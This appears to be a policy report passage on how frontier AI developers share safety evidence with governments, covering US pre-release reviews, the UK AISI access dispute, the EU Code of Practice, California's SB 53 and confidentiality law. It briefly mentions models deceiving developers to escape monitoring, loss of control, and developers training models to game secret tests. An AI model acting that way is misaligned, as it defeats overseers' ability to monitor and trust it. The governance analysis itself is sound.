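3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". The government's access is subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property.
4. The developer and the government choose together which trusted partners get early access, with the aim of strengthening the security of critical infrastructure.

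The order's 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, who may have the model for some time before the public does. News reports often shorten this to 30 days before release. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could give the government much less time and still follow the order. An unsigned draft had provided for 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that Trump had called off an earlier signing because he did not want the federal government to slow down innovation.

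The order rules out mandatory licensing or approval of new models, but Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity*, a legal commentary, predicts that participation will be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that stays out risks damage to its reputation and scrutiny from national security officials. Soon after the order, the government also used export controls to restrict access to two models. In mid-June, days after launching Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic disabled some access to both. According to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*, it was responding to a directive to suspend access for "any foreign national", including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

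Officials finished the detailed framework by the 1 August deadline but did not publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that these companies and Meta had not seen the details before a briefing in early August. Both accounts may be true if the final text differed from the draft. Semafor also expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already under way.

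OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in early September that the company had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review under this process, and he called the review "productive". He disclosed this voluntarily. CBS News noted that neither the companies nor the administration has to publish the results or say who took part.

### Whether the criteria should be secret

The case for secrecy rests on how the government uses the reviews. Semafor argued in a commentary that their real use is to give the government early knowledge of what is coming. That knowledge could help with cyber offence and defence, which a government would want to keep private anyway. On this view, the public loses little from secrecy, because few people expect the review to certify a model as safe.

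There are also practical reasons to keep the test questions and the exact threshold secret. A developer that knew the questions could train a model to do well or badly on them, and a published test of hacking skills would show other countries which skills the NSA considers dangerous. A developer that knew the threshold could be tempted to limit the effort it puts into its own tests so that its model scores below it.

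Critics compare the arrangement with other kinds of safety regulation. The same Semafor commentary observed that nobody uses secret methods to approve medicines or test car safety, and that keeping the whole process secret doesn't inspire confidence in the government's ability to protect people. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *White House to keep AI regulatory framework secret*, pointed to banking, where outside auditors need to know how regulators define a violation.

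On 9 September the same group and the Center for Democracy and Technology led a coalition that asked the president to publish the framework. More than 25 organisations signed, from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), the signatories accept that the government may have legitimate reasons to withhold parts of it. But they want the government to disclose the standards, requirements, structure and operational details, partly because Congress is considering its own rules for frontier AI.

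The coalition also worries about competition. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House had shown the framework to a selected group of companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. A company outside that group must decide whether to take part without knowing what it would be agreeing to. The harm may be limited for now because the reviews would apply only to American developers' most advanced products, according to a Politico report relayed by Semafor. But a small company that later builds such a model would still start at a disadvantage.

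The two sides disagree less than it seems, because different parts of the framework need different treatment. Constantin reported that the government had classified the benchmarks and thresholds but not the framework itself. The argument from cyber offence and defence justifies keeping the test questions secret, and probably the threshold. But it would not help an attacker to know how a developer applies, how long a review takes, who sees the model or what happens if the government finds a problem, so the coalition has the stronger case for publishing these procedures.

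The classified threshold also makes a safety case harder to write, because a developer cannot argue that its model stays below a threshold it has never seen. The developer has to rely on its own threshold or on the government's answer. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to accepting AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". If the public were told only that the NSA had not designated a model, it would have to rely on that kind of faith.

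### Developers' promises to notify governments

Some developers have also made promises about when they will approach a government. These promises matter most for a model the developer has not submitted for testing, because the government might otherwise not know about it. The Seoul commitment does not oblige signatories to share anything when a particular event occurs.

Under its current framework, Google DeepMind promises to inform appropriate authorities if it judges that a model at a Critical Capability Level poses an unmitigated and material risk. The company also decides which authorities are appropriate, so the promise does not guarantee that AISI would hear about a risk at the same time as CAISI.

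A more useful promise would be to notify the government when the developer's tests first show that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, whatever the developer thinks of its safeguards. The government could then examine the safeguards while there was still time to change them. The 30-day arrangement comes closer, since the NSA applies the threshold. But the process begins only when the developer asks for a decision, and no rule requires it to ask.

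### The dispute over who tests first

AISI's access depended on American companies and, from 2026, also on the American government. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords on 16 June that the institute had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable before their release. Less than three months later, Anthropic left the institute out of pre-release access.

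Claude Mythos 5.1 launched on 1 September for approved partners only. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reported that this was the first time AISI had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) described fears in Britain that frontier AI would be reviewed only in Washington. The opposition politician Ed Davey raised the matter with the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in the House of Commons. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reported Burnham's reply that AI poses risks to national security but could also help keep people safer.

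AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, addressed the omission in a letter to Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons Business and Trade Committee. He wrote that Anthropic had made clear at the time of release that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". He added that AISI was in daily conversation with its industry partners, including Anthropic, and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. He confirmed that AISI did not have Mythos 5.1 but did not explain why Anthropic had restricted it to American organisations.

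A possible reason emerged later in September, when Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until the US government had tested them. A senior American official said the White House wanted to review the models and secure US systems before the companies shared the models with partners. The official justified this by saying that the developers are American and that the White House had applied the same policy to every new frontier model, as relayed in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

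Whether this request explains the Mythos 5.1 decision is uncertain. Mint wrote that Anthropic appeared to have followed the request, but the Financial Times, which broke the earlier story, cited British officials who saw a "wider protectionist shift" among US technology companies. OpenAI and Anthropic did not answer ITPro's questions before it published. AISI's early access to GPT-6 Astra is consistent with the official's statement if American testers had the model first.

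Even a request that only sets the order of testing can effectively exclude AISI. If the American review takes most of the time before launch, AISI gets the model too late for the developer to act on its findings. A delay of a few weeks would matter less if the developer postponed the release until both institutes had finished, but as reported, the request did not require this.

On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the government had worked with Washington and the developers "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. He credited talks at the United Nations in New York and a meeting of AI developers that King Charles hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland, according to the Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* called this a reversal of the American policy. But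 Narayan's word "retain" suggests that Britain had never lost access, and The Indian Express noted that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss.

Narayan said that AISI was testing the latest generation of models and named one, Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so this example does not show that AISI had obtained the models in dispute. Asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on "someone else's technology" has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", but he was very confident that AISI would be able to test the latest models.

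### Relying on home governments

Under the Seoul commitment, developers are to share private information first with their home governments. For most leading developers outside China, that is the US government. The arrangement works for other countries only if the US government examines the material well and tells them what they need to know, and the dispute over AISI gives reason to doubt that it would tell them.

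The United States has a reasonable argument for getting access first. Each additional holder of a model that can break into computer systems could leak it, and early access gives a government time to repair its own weaknesses. But other countries have the same interest. Narayan said that two British pilot projects had used frontier AI to identify more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in government systems. The longer AISI waits for a model, the less time British officials have to prepare for what attackers may do with it or with similar models.

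Countries without a close relationship with Washington have less to rely on. Politico reported that the European Union was largely left out of discussions about Mythos and that it was unclear whether the European AI Office had received access, according to the law firm CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*. AI models can also endanger people far from the developer's country. Mint reported that an Australian government website was among the systems that AI models had targeted during testing.

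The quality of the home government's review is uncertain too. The Associated Press reported on 8 November that CAISI, which the administration had recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had no permanent head. It had hired and dismissed one director within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. Its allocation of $10 million a year was about one-eighth of the budget of Britain's AISI, even though the leading developers were in the United States and AISI had to ask for access.

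Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that political considerations could influence decisions about cybersecurity or biological weapons, or that CAISI might soften its findings to suit the industry. Others think closeness to the president could bring it more influence and money. CAISI no longer publishes its reports, so outsiders have little evidence to judge which is happening. When AISI tests the same model, it can notice something that CAISI missed or chose not to emphasise, but that check disappears if only the home government has access.

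Later American plans focus more on companies' own controls. In October the president created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On 3 December officials met the signatories of the White House Accord, a separate voluntary pledge. They agreed dates for internal controls, board committees and external auditors, but none for government testing or for sharing models with other countries, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

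## Laws that require developers to hand over safety evidence

Developers can leave a voluntary arrangement whenever they like, so the European Union and some American states have passed laws that require the largest developers to produce documents about severe risks. Some of these documents go to officials but not to the public. Under the European rules, a developer that signs the EU's code of practice has to justify the risk it is taking. California has a weaker requirement, that a developer describe its precautions and follow them.

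### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Its strictest duties for these models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning the risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. It may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument.

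Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including simulated attacks, and to assess and reduce its systemic risks. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. These duties have applied since August 2025, though developers have until August 2027 to bring older models into compliance.

The Act itself does not say how much risk is acceptable or require developers to submit a risk assessment before release. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can request the technical documentation, but developers do not have to send it unless asked.

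### The Model Report under the Code of Practice

Most of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance with the Act, while companies that don't sign have to show the Commission that their own methods are adequate. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

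Under that chapter, a signatory writes a Model Report for each model with systemic risk. The report contains:

- a description of the model, including its architecture, training, capabilities, expected uses and intended behaviour;
- a detailed justification for treating the systemic risks as acceptable, with the safety margins and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail;
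- an account of how the company decided to go ahead, and whether outsiders influenced the decision;
- the results of the risk assessment and the tests, with random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and a description of the safeguards and security measures;
- reports by external evaluators and security reviewers, or the reason there are none.

A Model Report resembles a safety case because it includes a justification. In the API example, the developer would have to use the justification to explain why a model below every red line poses an acceptable risk, and to state the conditions under which its argument holds, such as the safety margin.

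However, the Code leaves each signatory to define its own levels of risk and its own criteria for accepting them, so one company might adopt a limit like 10^-7 a year and another might use capability thresholds alone. The AI Office can question a developer's criteria, but it has no official figure to compare them with.

The Model Report is due by the time the model goes on the market. A signatory may take up to 15 more business days if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith, but it must send an interim report with the justification straight away. The office therefore receives the main argument no later than the release, and possibly on the same day, so officials may still be reading it when customers are already using the model. A nuclear regulator would have commented on drafts for years by that stage.

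Signatories must update the report when they have reason to think that something has seriously undermined the justification. For their most capable models, they normally send an update at least every six months. The Code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health or property. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights, within five days.

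### Redaction and outside evaluation in Europe

The AI Office is entitled to the Model Report without redactions, except those that national security law requires. Signatories have to publish only a summary, and only if and as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The AI Office should therefore be able to see the elicitation record even if the public summary omits it.

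The exception for national security could matter for American developers. If CAISI tests a model in a classified setting, the developer may be unable to pass on the results. The European reader would then lack part of the evidence for the report's nuclear or cyber sections, but the developer would still be complying with the Code.

Signatories must also have qualified, independent external evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, with two exceptions. A developer can skip external testing if its model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the full process. It can also skip this testing if it searched early for evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody suitable, but it must then account for the additional uncertainty in its risk assessment. Since the developer runs the search and judges who is qualified, the second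 exception could make external testing easy to avoid.

These evaluators test the model, but the Code does not require them to read the whole Model Report and judge whether its conclusion follows from the evidence. That task is left to the AI Office.

### The Commission's powers

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and information from a developer by a set date. If the answers are not enough to assess compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model through an API, or deeper access, including to the source code. It can then order the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the European market.

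A developer of a general-purpose model that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Like a voluntary assessor, the AI Office cannot be sure that a private report is complete, but a developer that hides a bad test result from the office risks a fine.

### California's SB 53

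The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, covers "frontier developers", meaning those that have trained or begun to train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. The model in the API example used exactly 10^26 operations in its first stage of training, so only its fine-tuning on human feedback takes it over the threshold. Most of the law's duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

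The law concerns "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Risks from information that is already public in much the same form do not count.

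This definition specifies how large a harm must be, but not what probability of that harm is acceptable. The objective in the API example specifies both. Without a limit on the probability, the state has no standard of safety that a developer could show it has met.

A large developer must publish a safety framework and review it every year. The framework describes how the company sets thresholds, applies mitigations, secures unreleased weights, uses outside assessors and handles risks from internal use, among other topics. If the company changes the framework materially, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons.

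The company must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. It summarises the risk assessments and their results, and states how far third-party evaluators took part. A company that used no such evaluators can comply by saying so. A system card can serve as the report. Giving a model to someone whose main purpose is to evaluate it does not count as release, so a developer can send an early version to CAISI or an assessor without publishing a report.

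OpenAI (2026) wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* for both SB 53 and the EU Code. The framework covers the four risks the Code names: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. SB 53 does not include manipulation among its three routes to catastrophe. OpenAI says its older *Preparedness Framework* includes internal practices beyond what the law requires.

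### What Californian officials receive

A large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. This is the only routine document that the state receives in private. It fills a gap in the transparency reports, which are due only when a developer releases a model to outsiders. A company may use a model for months to write code or run experiments before releasing it.

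The summary is due every three months "or pursuant to another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies in writing. The statute does not say how long the summary must be, whether it must include test results, or what the developer should conclude. It requires the office to review developers' incident reports but not these summaries, and it gives the office no express right to demand the full assessment. An official who found a summary implausible would have to ask the developer for more or persuade the state's Attorney General to investigate.

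Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring counts even if nobody is injured, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

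California may therefore never learn of some events that would invalidate a safety case. Theft of the weights would immediately invalidate the argument in the API example, but the developer would not have to report it to California until someone was hurt. Under the EU Code, the developer would have to report the breach within five days.

### Redaction and penalties under SB 53

SB 53 lets developers redact the documents they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. They must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years. In its early risk reports, Anthropic weighed commercial secrecy against the benefit to the public. SB 53 doesn't require this, so a developer can withhold a trade secret even if disclosing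 it would help readers a great deal.

The retention rule preserves evidence that investigators could use after an accident. But nobody has to compare the redacted and unredacted versions before then, and the statute does not give the Office of Emergency Services routine access to the unredacted version. The redaction rule also applies only to published documents. A developer has little need to redact the quarterly summary, since the developer decides what goes in it.

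California's penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, although smaller ones must also report incidents and publish a basic transparency report. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. In Europe, a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion could in principle be fined $600 million.

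A large developer also breaks the law if it fails to follow its own framework. This makes a voluntary policy enforceable, and a court can decide whether the company kept a clear promise. The rule also gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer that commits to testing every model with 100 attempts per task risks a penalty if it makes only 50, while one that commits to "appropriate" testing is fairly safe from one.

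A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. This rule applies to the claims in a published safety case. An honest mistake about the strength of a safeguard would probably be excusable, but leaving out a failed test might not be.

An official who cannot demand a full risk assessment may still learn from an employee that the summary left out something important. The law protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the Attorney General or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Developers cannot use contracts to prevent these reports. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to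 the person who raised the concern.

### Auditors and the other American laws

SB 53 does not require an audit, but two other Californian bills address who could carry one out. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state designate private organisations to certify AI developers, and certification would have given a developer a defence in some lawsuits over harm. This would reward developers for showing their evidence to an outsider, but also for choosing a lenient one. AB 1405, in its 2025 form, would have set up a public registry in which AI auditors had to enrol, with a channel for reporting misconduct. A registry helps clients and officials find out who an auditor is, but enrolment is little evidence that the auditor can judge a biological safety case.

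The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a guide to carrying out California's SB 53, notes that the law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's version is the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

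The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further, prohibiting developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. To comply, a company would have needed some argument that the remaining risk was reasonable. Later amendments dropped the prohibition and brought the act closer to California's, which requires frameworks and reports.

Illinois's SB 315 adds an annual independent audit of developers' evidence, starting in 2028. Neither California nor New York provides for regular outside review. How much the audit reveals will depend on what the auditor has to assess. If the auditor checks only compliance, a company could pass every year with a framework that was too weak from the start.

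A federal law could change these requirements. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and it lets California accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reports in place of its own. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, has not been enacted and so imposes no duties.

### The British committee's findings

Britain has a well-regarded testing institute but no frontier AI law. *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026 by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee (2026), identified ten gaps in the country's safeguards. Three concern the evidence for a safety case: the lack of statutory powers for model access, of independent verification of safety claims, and of adequate safety evidence before release.

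The committee praised AISI's work but pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will get a model before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act if AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had called for new legislation two months earlier in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). According to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, the Joint Committee found that regulators have no power to test systems before release or to block those with unacceptable risks.

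Developers told the Commons committee's hearings that they would not release unsafe models. But the evidence showed that companies use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Independent evaluators had no guaranteed access that would let them check. Former employees also described commercial pressure and contractual restrictions that can discourage staff from raising concerns.

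To close these gaps, the committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator, separate from AISI. Before deployment, developers of designated high-risk systems would have to substantiate their safety claims and give independent evaluators meaningful access. A material change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use would trigger a reassessment. The regulator could require independent verification, pause dangerous training and testing, and delay or prohibit deployment.

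The committee would also have ministers decide which risks society should accept, using technical evidence from AISI. By contrast, the EU Code and SB 53 let developers define their own criteria. Together, the committee's proposals come close to a safety case regime like those for nuclear plants, with a publicly set objective, a duty on the developer to show that it has been met, and a regulator that can refuse approval.

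Such a law would have limits. The committee notes that most of the advanced models come from companies in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction. A British regulator could stop a company from offering a model to British customers, but it would have a harder time obtaining evidence about a model that an American developer uses only internally. A large developer might also give up the British market rather than comply.

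### The government's response

The government has not committed to the bill. Before the report appeared, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), told the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, set out four principles to another parliamentary committee: human control, transparency, independent verification and "AI for good". *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, a transcript published by Byrne (2026), records him saying that independent experts, possibly embedded in the companies, should be able to check whether developers manage risks effectively.

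Byrne welcomed the principles and said they echoed his committee's report. He asked whether the companies would follow them, since Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham answered that the principles came from conversations with the leading developers, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry now thought intervention was necessary.

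10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says that AISI will publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. Burnham has asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. None of this would give the British government a right to see a safety case that a developer wanted to withhold.

### Safety cases or specific rules

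Lawmakers who want safe models can tell developers exactly what to do, or make them show that what they did was enough. Buhl and colleagues give two main reasons for preferring the second approach. Writing out the whole safety argument exposes weak steps to the developer and its reviewers. And because the developer chooses the methods, the legal requirement does not become outdated when the technology changes. They think very specific commitments may not suit future systems, which nobody yet understands well and whose safeguards are changing quickly.

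A law could require testers to make at least 20 attempts at each task. An inspector could check compliance in an afternoon and would catch a developer that reported a reassuringly low score after only one attempt. But a developer could comply while using poor prompts and no tools, and the rule might be far too weak a year later. In a safety case, the developer has to argue that its testers tried as hard as a determined attacker would. No fixed number of attempts can establish this, so a reviewer with the right expertise learns more from the developer's argument than from the number of attempts.

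The strength of this argument depends on the reviewer. A regulator without specialists in biology or machine learning may accept a poor explanation, in which case the rule would have worked better. Buhl and colleagues list the lack of capacity and processes for review among the main obstacles to using safety cases. They recommend that governments begin by encouraging developers to write and share them, and only consider making them part of regulation. That order was sensible in 2024, when the methods were at an early stage, but a long wait is harder to justify when models are already powerful enough to need safeguards.

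Ziosi and her co-authors start from an "evidence dilemma" that lawmakers face. If a government acts early, it may entrench policies that don't work, but if it waits, it may leave society exposed. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence for better laws later. The law depends on companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, and on public bodies to verify the companies' claims. Some of the report's contributors and advisers have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and California's Office of Emergency Services, all organisations that the law affects.

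Like a safety case, this approach has the advantage of leaving developers free to choose their methods, but it does not require them to persuade anyone that the result is safe enough. The statute also relies more on trust than on verification. It penalizes false statements and protects employees, but gives the state no right to test a model or routinely read an unredacted assessment. The Carnegie report accepts that California will need to strengthen its evaluation system and ensure that officials receive enough information about serious incidents.

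A good law would probably combine fixed rules with safety arguments. Fixed rules work well for matters that should not depend on anyone's judgement, such as when to report a theft, how long to keep records, and which details of a test the regulator must receive. Deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable requires an argument and a reviewer who can reject it. The EU Code has the most developed version of this combination, but its weakness is that the regulator may not see the argument until the model is already on sale.

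### The regimes compared

| Regime | Main evidence due | Recipient and timing | Check and maximum penalty | Argument that the system is safe enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Model Report and incident reports | AI Office, by release, almost always unredacted. Public summary where necessary. | External tests, then the Commission. 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. | Yes for signatories, by criteria they set themselves. Others must show that their own methods are adequate. |
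| California, SB 53 | Framework, transparency report, summaries of internal-use risk, incident reports | Public, by release, with explained redactions. Summaries to the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. | Attorney General. $1 million per violation. | No, descriptions and summaries only |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Framework and reports much like California's | Incident reports to the state within 72 hours, from January 2027 | Office in the Department of Financial Services. $1 million, then $3 million. | No. The amendments removed the ban on unreasonable risk. |
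| Illinois, SB 315 | Annual audit, within a framework similar to California's | Audits every year from 2028 | Independent auditor | An audit alone does not supply one |
| United Kingdom | None under a frontier AI law | AISI, if the developer agrees | No regulator with power over release | No. The Commons committee wants developers to substantiate their claims. |

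## How governments protect and use what they receive

A developer that hands over part of a safety case in confidence no longer controls who reads it. The government has to keep it from thieves and competitors while using it to judge whether a model is safe enough. Confidentiality law mostly covers when officials may refuse to publish a document, and puts few limits on how the government itself uses the evidence.

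### Delivery, storage and deletion

Buhl and colleagues advise governments to set up a secure platform for receiving safety cases and a body that can store them. California already has a platform for shorter documents. The California Cybersecurity Integration Center's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes a secure portal through which developers submit incident reports and summaries of the risks from internal use. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to limit access to reports on internal use to staff with a specific need to know.

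Government systems are not always secure. In 2023 hackers linked to China read the email of the US commerce secretary, whose department includes CAISI. Experts recommend strict security inside AI companies, and Kolt and colleagues want the same security to apply when developers send material out.

Deletion reduces the risk of theft but can destroy evidence. Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires authorities to delete data once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. US federal law, however, lets agencies destroy records only under schedules that the National Archives has approved. After an accident, investigators would want to know what officials had read before the model's release. An agency could delete the most hazardous files, such as a model's answers to biology questions, but keep its own assessment and a digital fingerprint of each file. If the developer later produced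 its copy of a file, investigators could use the fingerprint to check whether anyone had altered it.

### Requests for disclosure

Under the US Freedom of Information Act, anyone can ask CAISI for its records. Exemption 4 lets an agency withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information that it obtained from someone outside the federal government. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. An agreement with CAISI could provide that assurance, so the exemption can protect a safety case that a developer volunteers. The court also dropped an earlier test that generally required companies that had to submit information to show that its release would cause substantial competitive harm.

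The exemption covers what the developer supplied, but not necessarily what CAISI finds out for itself. If CAISI's biologists write and run a test, the agency may need another ground for withholding the results, such as classification. A separate law on joint research agreements between federal laboratories and companies can protect results for up to five years, but only if the parties chose that type of agreement. Agencies must also release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the exempt part.

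Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential business information, and the Trade Secrets Act requires them to withhold much of the same material. A federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without legal authority commits a crime punishable by up to a year in prison and loss of their job. Agencies normally notify a company before releasing its confidential information, and the company can ask a court to block the release. Neither law lets an agency refuse a demand from Congress.

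AISI belongs to a British government department, so the UK's Freedom of Information Act 2000 applies to it. Section 41 exempts information that a public body received from someone else if that person could sue for breach of confidence over its release. Section 43 exempts trade secrets and information whose release would be likely to harm commercial interests, but officials must disclose it unless the public interest in secrecy is stronger. Section 41 has no such test, but the public interest still matters because it can be a defence to a claim for breach of confidence. Both sections can protect material that developers volunteer. AISI's own test results did not come from the developer, so AISI would have to rely on section 43 or the national security exemption to withhold them.

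The confidentiality rules in Article 78 of the AI Act cover whatever authorities obtain in their work under the Act, whether or not the developer had to provide it. Their purpose, according to *Recital 167*, is cooperation based on trust between European and national authorities. Citizens can still request documents under the EU's general access rules, which protect commercial interests unless an overriding public interest requires disclosure.

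The Maltese lawyer Gauci (2025), in *Secrecy Without Oversight*, argues that Article 78 also keeps information from regulators. He points out that authorities may request only what is "strictly necessary", while a company can delay an investigation by claiming secrecy with little proof. The danger of delay is real, but his argument is weaker for frontier models because Article 78 mainly governs how authorities treat information they already hold, and the Commission's power to demand documents comes from other articles. Gauci himself cites a February 2025 ruling, *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that an authority or court, not the company, decides whether a trade secret justifies withholding information. That case concerned a person's right to an explanation of an automated credit decision, so it applies here only by analogy.

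He proposes giving companies 30 days to justify a claim of confidentiality, after which the regulator would see the material in a secure setting. For a model already on sale, it would be better to let the regulator read the material at once and settle later what the public may see.

California's exemption from its Public Records Act is narrower, covering three kinds of report: reports of critical safety incidents, assessments of risk from internal use, and reports by employees. It also appears to cover incident reports that developers volunteer about models below the frontier, because the same section of the law invites them. The exemption does not mention safety cases. If a developer attached one to a report or sent one separately, the state might have to rely on the general exemptions for trade secrets or the public interest to keep it secret.

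| Law | What it protects | Does it cover volunteered material? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Freedom of Information Act, exemption 4 | Confidential commercial information from outside the federal government | Yes, if the developer keeps it private | May not cover the agency's own test results |
| US Trade Secrets Act | Business secrets held by federal employees | Yes | Allows disclosure that another law authorises |
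| UK Freedom of Information Act, sections 41 and 43 | Information received in confidence, and commercial interests | Yes | The public interest can require disclosure |
| EU AI Act, Article 78 | Information obtained in work under the Act | Yes | Leaves the EU's general access rules in place |
| California, SB 53 | Three named kinds of report | Only incident reports that the law invites | Does not name safety cases |

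### Sharing with other agencies and use in enforcement

California's Attorney General and Office of Emergency Services may pass incident and employee reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government. They must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, security and public safety. The clause does not mention the summaries of internal-use risk. California's exemption does not bind a federal agency that receives a report from the state, so the agency would need a ground under federal law to withhold it.

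Article 78 allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if the two sides have a confidentiality arrangement. AISI and CAISI are not regulators, so this provision may not cover them. Within Europe, the European Commission's *Article 74* has national authorities that supervise AI systems report each year to the Commission and to competition authorities, so information gathered for one purpose can reach officials with a different one. The rule does not govern the AI Office's supervision of general-purpose models, but a developer may still wonder which other officials will read its evidence.

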